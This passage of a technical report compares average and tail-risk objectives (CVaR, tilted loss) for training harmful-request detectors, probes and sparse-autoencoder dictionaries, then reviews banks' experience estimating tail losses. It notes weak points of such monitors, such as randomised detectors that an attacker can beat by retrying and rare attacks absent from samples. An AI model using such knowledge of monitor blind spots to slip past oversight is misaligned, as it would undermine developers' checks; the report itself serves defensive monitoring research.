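The maximum over groups is not law-invariant, so it can favour a different detector, as it did in the earlier comparison of two detectors with different miss rates on a rare kind of harm. Hu and colleagues similarly make a different choice of detector possible by letting the opponent change only the proportions of groups the developer has specified.

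The equivalence also affects tuning. A developer who trains several detectors and keeps the one with the lowest CVaR of error counts will keep one with the lowest error rate, provided that rate is below α.

### Choosing a detector at random

The proof applies only to detectors that always give the same answer to the same input. Zhai and colleagues avoid the equivalence by training several models and picking one at random for each query. In their example, five models each have an error rate of 10%, and no two are wrong on the same example. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 10%. With random picking, no example has more than a 20% chance of an error, so CVaR falls to 0.2 while the average error rate stays at 10%. They prove that a randomised model never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error.

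Tests on a table of criminal records and three image datasets used 50 or 100 models per dataset, trained with more weight on examples that earlier models got wrong. For small α, the ensembles had much lower CVaR than a single model trained on average loss. For large α, the method put nearly all the weight on the first, ordinary model.

Choosing a model at random suits a safety detector badly, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of getting through, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten succeeds. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using the example of someone who reapplies for a credit card until a randomised model approves it. In the five-model example, a majority vote would be better than a random draw because it would get every example right, so it would also be the better choice under the average objective.

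### Cross-entropy and unlimited capacity

Detectors train on cross-entropy, which can take any positive value, so the formula for CVaR does not apply directly. Holland proves a related result for detectors that can represent any function of the input. If such a detector minimises the tilted loss with cross-entropy or many similar losses, it also has the lowest possible error rate at a threshold of 50%. Hu and colleagues prove a similar theorem for their robust objectives.

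For the tilted loss, a short calculation gives a stronger result. Take an input with a probability p of harm and let q be the detector's score. Minimising the tilted loss means minimising the mean of exp(t × loss), which for this input is

p/q^t + (1 − p)/(1 − q)^t

The slope is zero when

q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1/(1 + t))

At t = 1, the odds implied by the score are the square root of the true odds. A 10% chance of harm has odds of 1/9, which become odds of 1/3 and a score of 25%. The score moves towards 50% but never crosses it, so decisions at a 50% threshold are unchanged. The ranking is also unchanged, because the score rises whenever the true probability does. A threshold of 1% on the true probability corresponds to one of about 9% on the tilted score. With unlimited capacity and data, the developer can therefore train on the tilted loss, reset the threshold and get the same detector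 as with average loss.

Holland's theorem does not apply to CVaR, because CVaR ignores changes in losses below its cut-off. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) proves that the true probability is then not always the best prediction. In the paper's example, one answer is right 80% of the time and the cut-off is 0.5. The best prediction for that answer is about 61%, because its loss has then fallen to 0.5 and more confidence would bring no further benefit.

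Training a safety detector on CVaR instead of average loss can erase useful distinctions between prompts. Suppose half of all prompts have a 1% chance of being harmful and the other half have a 0.1% chance. Minimizing average loss gives them scores of 1% and 0.1%. Minimizing CVaR at α = 5%, the average loss over the worst 5% of examples, gives both a score of 11%, because harmful prompts make up 0.55% of all examples and so 11% of that tail. Lowering the safer half's score would raise the loss on its harmful prompts, which are in the tail, and reduce the loss only on harmless prompts that the tail can leave out. No threshold can then flag the riskier half without also flagging the safer half.

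Minimising CVaR can even fail to minimise the error rate. If every prompt had a 10% chance of being harmful, the score that minimises CVaR at α = 5% would be 50% for every prompt. A detector with a 50% threshold might then flag every prompt and be wrong on 90% of them. So CVaR can yield a different detector even with unlimited capacity, but in these two examples that detector is no better than the one from average loss, and usually worse.

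### A detector that cannot fit every example

If capacity is limited, the tilted loss and the maximum can also select a different detector. Holland shows this with three points on a plane and two linear classifiers. In a detection version of this example, an ordinary harmful prompt and an ordinary harmless prompt lie on opposite sides of a boundary, at the same distance from it. A rare attack lies on the harmless side, twice as far from the boundary.

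In this example, the two ordinary prompts each make up 45% of the data and the attack makes up 10%. Detector 1 gives the three prompts log-odds of harm of 2, −2 and −4, so it gets only the attack wrong. Detector 2 reverses every sign, so it catches the attack but gets both ordinary prompts wrong.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each ordinary prompt | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Loss on the rare attack | 4.02 | 0.02 |
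| Error rate | 10% | 90% |
| Average loss | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| Tilted loss, t = 1 | 1.88 | 2.03 |
| Tilted loss, t = 2 | 2.87 | 2.08 |
| CVaR, α = 10% | 4.02 | 2.13 |
| Maximum | 4.02 | 2.13 |

Minimising the average or the tilted loss at t = 1 selects detector 1. Minimising the tilted loss at t = 2, CVaR or the maximum selects detector 2, which flags every ordinary harmless prompt and misses every ordinary harmful one. This choice looks especially bad because only two detectors are available. If a linear probe could have any weights, minimising the maximum would give all three prompts a score of 50%, because no straight boundary can classify all of them correctly.

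The example proves that the objectives can yield different detectors, but not that the tail objective yields the more useful one. Holland sees no conflict between the equivalence theorems and experiments in which the tilted loss helped with rare classes, because real models have limited capacity and optimisers often fail to find the best solution.

Hu and colleagues also show that, for binary classifiers of any capacity, every solution where the robust objective has zero slope is also a zero-slope solution for the average of some steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. For the tilted loss, the steeper loss is exp(t × loss). With cross-entropy at t = 1, this is 1 divided by the probability the classifier assigns to the right answer. Someone who prefers to train on average loss could therefore obtain the same detector by changing the loss on individual examples.

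### When misses cost more than false alarms

The equivalence fails when misses and false alarms are weighted differently, even if the loss only counts errors. Suppose we compare two detectors on 10,000 examples, with each miss weighted 10 and each false alarm weighted 1.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 50 (0.5%) | 100 (1%) |
| False alarms | 1,000 (10%) | 100 (1%) |
| Average cost | 0.15 | 0.11 |
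| CVaR, α = 1% | 5.5 | 10 |

The tail holds the 100 examples with the highest loss. A's tail has 50 misses and 50 false alarms, with a total loss of 550. B's tail has 100 misses, with a total loss of 1,000. A therefore has the lower CVaR, although B has the lower average loss. The error rate no longer determines the distribution of losses, because detectors with the same error rate can have different numbers of misses.

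Supporters of the average can reply that the developer has set the loss for a miss too low. If a miss has loss c, the average loss is 0.005c + 0.1 for A and 0.01c + 0.01 for B, so A is better whenever c exceeds 18. A developer who prefers A can therefore raise the loss for a miss and keep the average as the objective. This approach also fits the rule for deriving an alarm threshold from losses.

The average also has the advantage here of counting every false alarm. When misses alone do not fill the tail but misses and false alarms together do, CVaR in this example equals 1 + 9m/α, where m is the share of examples that are misses, so extra false alarms add nothing. A detector that flagged every input would have a CVaR of 1 and beat both A and B. A tail objective for costs therefore needs a separate limit on false alarms or a term for harmless examples.

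### Networks that fit all their training data

Holland tested how the objective affects neural networks trained to classify images in four standard datasets. He tried ten settings for each objective and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. For the tilted loss, the best tilt was zero, which is the ordinary average, in all five trials on all four datasets. For CVaR, the selected tail averaged between 54% and 86% of the examples, depending on the dataset. Test accuracy was essentially the same for every objective.

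Selecting by accuracy already favours average performance, and Holland did not measure performance on rare groups. The tests therefore suggest that tail objectives do not improve overall accuracy, but they do not show whether detectors trained on those objectives catch more cases of rare harm. Two other methods pushed losses back up when they fell too low, which violates monotonicity. They reached similar accuracy with much lower average test loss, and Holland proves that methods of this kind can avoid the equivalence.

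A further difficulty is that large networks can often classify every training example correctly. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that giving some examples more weight in the average affected networks early in training, but the effect faded once the networks could separate the training data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a theoretical explanation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

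*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to weights that change during training, as in group DRO. Its simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each training step adds some multiple of each example's input to the parameters. If no input is a weighted sum of the others, only one set of parameters reachable this way fits every label exactly. The weights change the path and speed of training, but any method that brings the training loss to zero ends at those same parameters. In a small test with six digit images and 784 parameters, average loss, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same model.

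Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the parameters keep growing and only their direction settles. For a confident, correct answer, the loss is roughly exp(−m), where m is the log-odds of the right answer. Multiplying that loss by 100 is the same as subtracting log 100, or about 4.6, from m, and this fixed shift stops mattering as m grows. For linear models, the direction converges to the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. This is a worst-case criterion, so with enough training, minimizing the average loss also leads to a kind of worst-case solution.

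The classification theorem requires every example to keep some weight, so it does not cover CVaR, which gives no weight to examples outside its tail. The neural network theorems apply only to very wide networks and mostly to squared loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that earlier demonstrations all used losses with exponential tails, such as cross-entropy. According to Zhai and colleagues, a loss that falls more slowly can make the final linear classifier depend on the weights.

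### Regularisation and early stopping

Developers can preserve the effect of the weights by preventing a perfect fit, for example with L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters or movement away from their starting values. Byrd and Lipton found that this restored some of the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, also did so, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. They questioned whether developers should have to control the weighting indirectly, through the size of a penalty.

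Zhai and colleagues prove that the penalty must be large enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data if it is to produce a different model. If a very wide network trained with squared loss still reaches a training loss below a small value ε, its outputs differ from those of ordinary training by at most order √ε. In their six-image test, the three methods still converged to the same model with a penalty of 0.1, but not with a penalty of 10.

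The other method is to stop training early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of two others. With average loss, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and separate them from the rare ones by step 150, but could not tell the rare digits apart until step 183. With weighted losses, it had learned all three distinctions about equally well by step 70.

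In a simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the training labels. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, ordinary training learns to distinguish the common classes about √R times as fast as the rare ones, or about 3.2 times as fast when R is 10. Suitable weighting makes the speeds roughly equal, but weighted and ordinary training reach the same final model.

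Early stopping therefore helps if the developer stops after the weighted detector has learned the rare cases but before ordinary training would have learned them too. This is consistent with group DRO's large gains on some image benchmarks when training ended early. But Zhai and colleagues cite comparisons on more realistic tasks in which robust methods did not clearly beat training on average loss, even with early stopping.

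### What this means for linear probes

Even a small linear probe can fit every training label if each example's activation vector has at least as many numbers as there are training examples, and no example's vector is a weighted sum of the others. The Gemini dataset has 3,175 training prompts, so a vector of 3,175 numbers would be enough. The ratio of input numbers to examples therefore matters more than the probe's size alone.

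Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study the case where this ratio, δ, lies between 0 and 1. They retrain only the last linear layer of a network, which is much like training a probe on its activations. For squared loss and two normally distributed classes, they derive the weight on the rare class that makes the error rates equal. If the rare class has a share r and the common class is R times as large, the weight is

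R + (R − 1) × δ/(2r − δ)

With r = 20% and δ = 0.2, R is 4 and the weight is 7. If δ is 2r or more, no weight makes the error rates equal. Tests on real images followed the same pattern, and smaller samples required heavier weights. Two or three dimensions captured 99% of the variation in the data, so the relevant number of dimensions can be much smaller than the length of the activation vector.

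Their formulas also let us compare weighting with moving the threshold. With r and δ both 0.2, as before, and the class centres four standard deviations apart, ordinary training has an error rate of 9.4% on the rare class and 1.7% on the common one. A weight of 7 makes both error rates 5.5%, but keeping the ordinary detector and moving its threshold makes both 4.2%. Heavy weights make the probe rely more on a few examples, so its boundary is noisier.

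This comparison favours average loss when harmful and harmless examples are imbalanced. It leaves open which objective is better for rare kinds of harm, where weighting examples in the loss can change how the detector ranks inputs, which moving the threshold cannot do. Even there, the mix of training data may matter more than the retraining method. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) attributes most of the improvement from retraining the last layer on held-out data to better group balance in those data.

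## Rare concepts in dictionaries trained on tail loss

If every error counts the same, average and tail objectives favour the same classifier. That result doesn't cover dictionaries, because each activation has a reconstruction error that varies by degree. Two dictionaries with the same average error can spread it very differently across activations, so a tail objective could change a dictionary more than it changes a classifier. The resulting dictionary is also harder to judge, because a developer can't tell from a low loss which feature to use as a detector or where to set its alarm threshold.

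### Why the average favours common concepts

Rare cases carry as little weight in a dictionary's average loss as in a classifier's. If each feature saves 1 unit of squared error whenever it is active, a feature for a concept in one token out of ten lowers the average by 0.1, while one for a concept in one token out of a million lowers it by 0.000001. When the number of features is limited, using one to describe commas slightly more precisely lowers the average more than using it for the rare concept, however dangerous that concept is.

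*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an Anthropic dictionary that had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops. Anthropic estimates that a dictionary may need a billion features to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

Rarity also slows learning. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging scales the update to an isolated feature by how often it is active. For the same error, a feature active on 0.1% of tokens gets updates 100 times smaller than one active on 10%. In a simplified model, the Adam optimiser narrows that gap to about tenfold at best.

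*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that purple underparts were so rare in a set of bird photographs that the dictionary learned no feature for them. Rarity may not be the only obstacle. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) found that dictionaries recovered only 9% of the true features in synthetic data.

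### The first test of a tilted objective

Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average over each training batch with the tilted loss, using extreme tilts of 500 and 10^9. At a tilt of 500, an item whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets 148 times the weight, so nearly all the weight goes to the worst item in the batch. Because the weighting is done within each batch, this is still a tail objective rather than the maximum over the whole dataset. The worst item in a random batch of 64 comes from the worst 5% of the data 96% of the time, and in a batch of 4,096 it comes from the worst 0.1% about 98% of the time.

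The smallest experiment used TinyStories-1M, a million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. The researchers trained two dictionaries of 64 features on its activations, one with average loss and one with a tilt of 10^9. The tilted dictionary had a lower maximum error and a slightly higher average error, as expected from its objective. Its errors on rare tokens were also lower and less variable. Its features pointed in more varied directions, and 40 principal components were needed to account for their variation, compared with 21 for the average-loss dictionary.

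Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, then described each feature and scored the variety of text that activated it. The tilted dictionary had more features at both extremes of this score. One responded to children's stories in general, and another only to the word "an" when a story introduced something new. Neither obviously represents a rare concept.

### Physics and toxic text

For the larger experiments, Muhamed and colleagues started from an existing dictionary of 16,384 features for Google's Gemma-2b. For physics, they used about 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a large collection of web pages. For toxicity, they used 4,072 tokens to retrieve 5.25 million. They then fine-tuned the dictionary on the retrieved text, with either average or tilted loss.

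A token counts as covered if it is among the ten tokens that at least one feature most strongly promotes in the model's output. With average loss, dictionaries fine-tuned on the retrieved text covered many more rare tokens than those fine-tuned on general web text. With tilted loss, rare tokens made up an even larger share of the covered tokens. This share grew with the tilt on physics text but was the same for both tilts on toxic text.

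The researchers rescaled each dictionary's total coverage to 1, which weakens the comparison between average and tilted loss. Suppose one dictionary covers 800 common tokens and 200 rare ones, and another covers 300 and 100. Rare tokens make up 20% of the first dictionary's coverage and 25% of the second's, even though the second covers half as many of them. The tilted physics dictionary did activate fewer features overall than the one fine-tuned on average loss.

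To test how interpretable the features were, Muhamed and colleagues had Claude write an explanation of each feature from ten examples, then use it to predict which of ten new examples would activate the feature. Claude predicted most accurately with explanations of the tilted dictionary's features. It did no better with the specialised dictionary trained on average loss than with the general one. Muhamed and colleagues attribute the improvement to the tilted dictionary's coarser features, which are easier to describe. But a coarse feature such as "scientific writing" may be easy to predict and still be useless for detecting a request for a nerve agent.

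The researchers conclude that tilted loss trades precision for recall. They say it yields broader coverage than average loss, which misses rare concepts, but less control than average loss allows with its narrow features. For a monitor, this would mean fewer misses and more false alarms, but the researchers inferred the trade-off from how the features behaved and did not measure either rate. They also propose, but did not test, tagging the features that respond to rare concepts and investigating any input that strongly activates one.

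An error in the paper's worked example weakens its formal argument for interpretability. The argument is based on the number of bits needed to record which features are active in a dataset of 900 common points and 100 rare ones. In the example, tilting raises each feature's activation rate from 10% to 12% on common points and lowers it from 50% to 10% on rare ones. The paper calculates a saving of 25.2 bits per feature, but it uses an increase of 0.031 bits per common point when the correct figure is 0.060. With that correction, the tilted version needs about 1.2 bits more per feature. Other activation rates could still favour tilting, but the paper assumes the changes in activation rates rather than deriving them from the objective.

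### The rise from 76.0% to 88.5%

The paper's best-known result comes from a separate experiment that did not use the tilted loss. A classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. Muhamed and colleagues used dictionaries to find the features that carried gender information and switched them off. They then measured accuracy on the combination of gender and profession, out of the four, where the classifier did worst.

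General dictionaries raised this figure from 24.4% to 76.0%. Dictionaries fine-tuned on 8 million tokens of text similar to five biographies raised it to 88.5%. Both sets used average loss, so the 12.5-point improvement is evidence for selecting relevant data, not for the tail objective.

| Dictionaries used to edit the classifier | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
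| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Fine-tuned on selected text | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, with one eighth of the features | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| One eighth of the features, fine-tuned on selected text | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Retraining the edited classifier nearly eliminated the difference between the full-sized dictionaries. Selected data helped far more when the dictionary was small and lacked relevant features. The method also used labelled examples from all four groups to choose which features to remove, and a developer facing an unknown bias would not have those examples.

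### What a high reconstruction error means

A tail objective helps with rare concepts only if those concepts cause the highest losses. Noise that no feature could capture can also cause high loss. So can passages that contain many ordinary concepts, because the loss includes the sparsity penalty.

The squared error also depends on the length of the activation vector. If a dictionary leaves 1% of an activation's squared length unexplained, the squared error is 1 for an activation of length 10 and 10,000 for one of length 1,000. Language models do produce such outliers. Delisle and Tan (2026) studied unusually large values that occur at a few token positions and may have little to do with the text in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the middle layers of ten models, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in activations.

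A dominant direction in the activations can make a dictionary look much better than it is. For Qwen-2.5-7B, dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. They reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so in this case it distorted the explained-variance score more than the reconstruction error. Under a tilted loss, however, a single activation with a large norm could dominate the loss for an entire batch.

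Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This cut the remaining error by 33.9% for Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models tested. It also made important features more stable across training runs. Without the remedy, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 had no match in a dictionary from another run, so a monitor that relied on tagged features could lose them when developers retrained the dictionary. In the affected models, the remedy raised the share of these top features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

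A high reconstruction error can also signal that an input is unfamiliar. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) combines this error with the number and rarity of active features to flag such inputs. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026), discarding the reconstruction error lowered a detector's AUROC from 0.8724 to 0.8368. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

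Tail training could weaken this warning, since it reduces the largest errors. Muhamed and colleagues would accept a weaker warning in return for features that identify the rare concept, because a raw error doesn't distinguish one kind of rare input from another. But a smaller error doesn't guarantee such a feature. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested several designs on synthetic data and found that the best at recovering the true features reconstructed the data poorly. Another design achieved good reconstruction by exploiting overlaps between features, without learning the true ones. Features may also become less reliable on unfamiliar text. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that an optimal dictionary's features must meet, and found that real dictionaries met them on their training data but increasingly failed as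 the test data differed more from it.

### Other ways to capture rare concepts

Widening the dictionary is the simplest alternative, but standard designs gain little from it. Vafaii and colleagues widened dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B from 16,384 to 524,288 features and measured how well a single feature could detect a concept across 113 tasks. Two standard designs improved by about 0.6 percentage points.

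Their own method improved from 77.1% to 78.9%. It divides each feature's update by roughly how often the feature is active, so that rare and common features are learned at similar speeds. In the simplified case they analyse, this changes how fast training reaches the best dictionary but not which dictionary is best. Some of the neglect of rare concepts may therefore come from slow optimisation rather than from the average objective. On synthetic data, the method was the best at detecting the rarest quarter of features. It takes more computation, and it changes how the dictionary decides which features are active, which may account for part of the gain.

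In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed the sparsity penalty to discourage features that are active on more than about 10% of tokens. This removed most of these features and slightly worsened reconstruction, but the frequencies of the other features stayed much the same. They had more success fine-tuning dictionaries on targeted data, in this case chat conversations, which closed about half the gap between dictionary features and an ordinary linear probe on a test of detecting harmful requests.

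### Dictionaries compared with probes

Smith and colleagues trained that linear probe on 4,046 examples, and its AUROC was above 0.999 on new datasets and new jailbreaks. A single dictionary feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data.

The dictionary had lost some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions had an AUROC 0.048 lower on the new data than one trained on the original activations. After fine-tuning on chat data, the difference was 0.039. Dictionaries did help the team find a flaw in the training data, where only the harmless prompts contained questions.

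Other comparisons mostly agree. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) simulated a developer choosing among five standard methods by their validation results. Adding dictionary-based probes to the choices didn't help, even with few training examples or unequal classes. On eight datasets where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, dictionary-based probes often did worse than ordinary ones. The rarest class in these tests still made up 5% of the examples, so the results are weak evidence about very rare harm. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found no clear benefit from dictionary features in detecting lies by Gemma-2-27B, except in some tests in a setting involving pressure to cause harm.

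No published study appears to show that a tail-trained dictionary detects more harm at a fixed false alarm rate. Muhamed and colleagues did not report miss rates for harmful text, and the comparisons with probes used dictionaries trained on average loss. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses only general-purpose public dictionaries and lists task-specific training as future work.

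The test suggested earlier for probes would also work for dictionaries. It would compare two dictionaries fine-tuned on the same text, one with each objective, and a linear probe.

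## What banks learned about estimating tail losses

Training or comparing detectors by their tail loss requires estimating that loss from a small share of the examples. Banks have had the same problem with trading losses since the early 1990s, and they can check each estimate against the next day's result. Their record is useful evidence on whether tail losses can be estimated well enough to base decisions on.

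### From VaR to expected shortfall

Large banks adopted VaR because it reduces a trading portfolio to one figure, the loss the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, allowed banks to base their capital requirements on their own VaR models. The most common method is historical simulation. A bank takes its current positions, calculates what they would have gained or lost on each day of the past few years, and finds the loss that would have been exceeded on only 1% of those days.

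Regulators test these models by counting exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeded VaR. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng's *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* describes a scheme in which a bank with up to four exceptions in the past year must hold three times its VaR as capital. The multiplier rises with each further exception and reaches four at ten. This test has little statistical power. Over 250 days, a correct model has an 11% chance of five or more exceptions, while a model with twice the intended exception rate has a 44% chance of four or fewer.

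After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee decided to replace VaR at α = 1% with expected shortfall (CVaR) at α = 2.5%. The main reason, according to its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), was that VaR ignores the size of losses beyond the cut-off. The review adds that the old rules had encouraged banks to take on tail risk. The Committee expected the new measure to capture about as much risk as the old one, and to be generally more stable and often less sensitive to extreme outliers.

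The two measures are nearly equal when losses follow a normal distribution, at 2.33 standard deviations for VaR and 2.34 for expected shortfall. Which estimate is more stable depends on the tail. With 1,000 days of normal losses, the standard error is about 5.1% of the estimate for VaR and 4.3% for expected shortfall. But if the chance of a loss above x falls only as 1/x³, a common description of market losses, VaR is more stable, with a standard error of 10.5% compared with 13.3% for expected shortfall.

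The Committee also changed the data. Banks had calibrated their models to current market conditions, so they entered the crisis with too little capital. The 2013 proposal would have them use the worst 12 months in a record that goes back at least to 2005. Many of the prices in a bank's model have no record that long, so the bank would calculate expected shortfall for the stress period from a reduced set of prices and scale it up:

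ES = ES(reduced set, stress period) × ES(full set, now) / ES(reduced set, now)

If the three values on the right are 40, 12 and 10, the result is 48. The formula assumes that the missing prices would have added the same proportion of risk in the crisis as they do today. Where the Committee doubted that banks could model a risk at all, as with securitised loans, it required them to use a standard formula. For individual risk factors with poor data, it required extra capital based on stress scenarios.

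Adoption is still incomplete. Japan adopted the rules in March 2024, according to A-Team Insight, a trade publication. The EU has postponed them several times, most recently to 1 January 2027, and A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026) describes a three-year measure to offset their effect on capital. According to KPMG, the UK will also start on 1 January 2027, but the rules for internal models that use expected shortfall will start on 1 January 2028. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reports that the new proposal US regulators issued in March 2026 has no deadline.

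Few banks may end up estimating expected shortfall for much of their trading. *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers expect planned reforms to increase the use of internal models only slightly, on a limited number of trading desks. The other desks would use the standard formula, with weights set by regulators.

### Too cautious in calm years

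*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O’Brien, 2001) compares the VaR estimates of six large US banks with their daily trading results, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) uses a sample of the six largest Canadian banks. The table counts each bank's trading days separately and splits the US sample at the crisis of August to October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed.

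| Sample | Trading days | Exceptions expected at 1% | Actual exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six US banks, outside the 1998 crisis | 3,255 | 33 | 2 |
| Six US banks, August to October 1998 | 385 | 4 | 14 |
| Six Canadian banks | 7,354 | 74 | 2 |

Berkowitz and O'Brien attribute much of the caution to ordinary practice. Banks left fee income out of VaR but included it in the trading results they compared with VaR. Some calculated VaR separately for currencies, interest rates and other positions and added up the figures, as if all of them would have their worst days at once. Pérignon and colleagues also point to this neglect of diversification, and estimate that the Canadian banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%. In *Comments on “How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?”*, Manganelli (2001) lists another cause, that regulators penalised banks for too many exceptions but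 not for too few.

Correcting the average level did not solve the problem. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit from its results, the exception rate rose to about 1%, but the additional exceptions made the cluster in late 1998 worse.

The count also doesn't measure how large the exceptions are. One US bank had three exceptions in 586 days, half the expected number, so its model was sound by the regulators' count. On those three days, its losses exceeded VaR by an average of 5.84 standard deviations of its daily results.

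### Too slow when conditions changed

In 2007, by contrast, bank models underestimated losses. After markets deteriorated that summer, UBS reported 16 exceptions at the 99% level, its first since 1998, and Credit Suisse reported seven. A correct model would produce fewer than one per quarter on average.

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Before June 2007, losses exceeded VaR on close to 0% of days at most of the banks. Afterwards, they exceeded it on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. At those two, average VaR was at most 30% of the loss actually exceeded on 1% of days.

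Over the whole period, the exception rates of four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%. Begley and colleagues report that 15 global banks averaged 0.62 exceptions per quarter between 2002 and 2012, close to the rate of about 0.63 expected at 1%. An exception rate can therefore be almost exactly right over a decade even if the loss estimates are too high in most years and far too low in a crisis.

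The models adjusted slowly because they relied on long histories. The banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied used one to five years of market data, and their VaRs took months to catch up with the crisis. US rules had also required at least a year of history, which limited how fast an estimate could change.

A much simpler model, known as GARCH, reacts faster. It ignores the bank's positions and forecasts the variance of tomorrow's result from recent results:

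σ²(tomorrow) = b₀ + b₁σ²(today) + b₂ε²(today)

where ε is the difference between today's result and its forecast, and the three constants come from past data. During the 1998 crisis, this model raised VaR by 80% to 250% at four of the five US banks that had exceptions. The banks' own VaRs changed by between −20% and +30%. GARCH still had 20 exceptions in those three months, more than the banks' 14, because its VaRs had been much lower to begin with. In the later crisis, it had fewer exceptions than the banks' models and they did not cluster, but the rate was still above 1%. It also overreacted to large losses on single days.

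### Ten examples in the tail

Tail estimates are imprecise even when conditions stay the same. With 10,000 examples and α = 0.1%, the estimate of CVaR is the average of only ten losses. If s is the standard deviation of the losses in the tail, the standard error for a large sample is approximately

√{[s² + (1 − α)(CVaR − VaR)²] / (αN)}

The second term accounts for the cut-off itself being an estimate. Since αN is the number of examples in the tail, halving the error takes four times as many examples. The table applies this formula, and the corresponding one for VaR, to 10,000 independent losses at α = 0.1%.

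| Shape of the loss distribution | Standard error of VaR | Standard error of CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Exponential | 4.6% | 5.7% |
| Chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³ | 10.5% | 21% |
| Chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x^2.5 | 12.6% | 31% |

In the third row, CVaR needs four times as many examples as VaR for the same relative accuracy. If the chance of a loss exceeding x falls as 1/x² or more slowly, s is infinite, so the formula gives no finite error.

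Yasuhiro Yamai and Toshinao Yoshiba reached the same conclusion when they compared the two measures. As O'Brien and Szerszen summarise it, expected shortfall needs a larger sample than VaR to be equally accurate, and its precision is a particular concern when tails are heavy. Banks typically have a few years of daily data, but Jon Danielsson and Chen Zhou later concluded that the estimates need about 50 years of it, or some 12,500 observations, to behave as large-sample theory predicts.

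Sampling error is a bigger problem when a developer uses the estimates to choose between detectors. Suppose 100 training runs produce equally good detectors, each with exponential losses and a true CVaR of 7.9, and each CVaR estimate has a standard error of 0.45. If the errors in the estimates are independent, the lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 6.8 on average, so the chosen detector will look 14% better than it is. Testing all the detectors on the same examples reduces this bias, because the errors in their estimates then tend to go in the same direction.

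The formula also does not account for failures missing from the sample. A type of attack that makes up one in 100,000 inputs has a 90% chance of not appearing among 10,000 examples.

### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory uses moderately large losses to estimate the size of rarer ones. In the 1970s, August Balkema, Laurens de Haan and James Pickands proved that for a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. Its scale parameter σ sets the typical size of an excess, and its shape parameter ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. A ξ of zero gives an exponential tail, a positive ξ gives a heavier one, and a negative ξ gives a tail with an upper limit.

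Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, set out a version of the method with these steps:

1. Choose a threshold u below the VaR of interest.
2. Subtract u from every loss above it to get the excesses.
3. Calculate their mean m and variance v.
4. Set ξ = (v − m²)/(2v) and σ = m(v + m²)/(2v).
5. Let r be the share of losses above u, divided by α. Then CVaR = u + [σ/(1 − ξ)] × [1 + (r^ξ − 1)/ξ].

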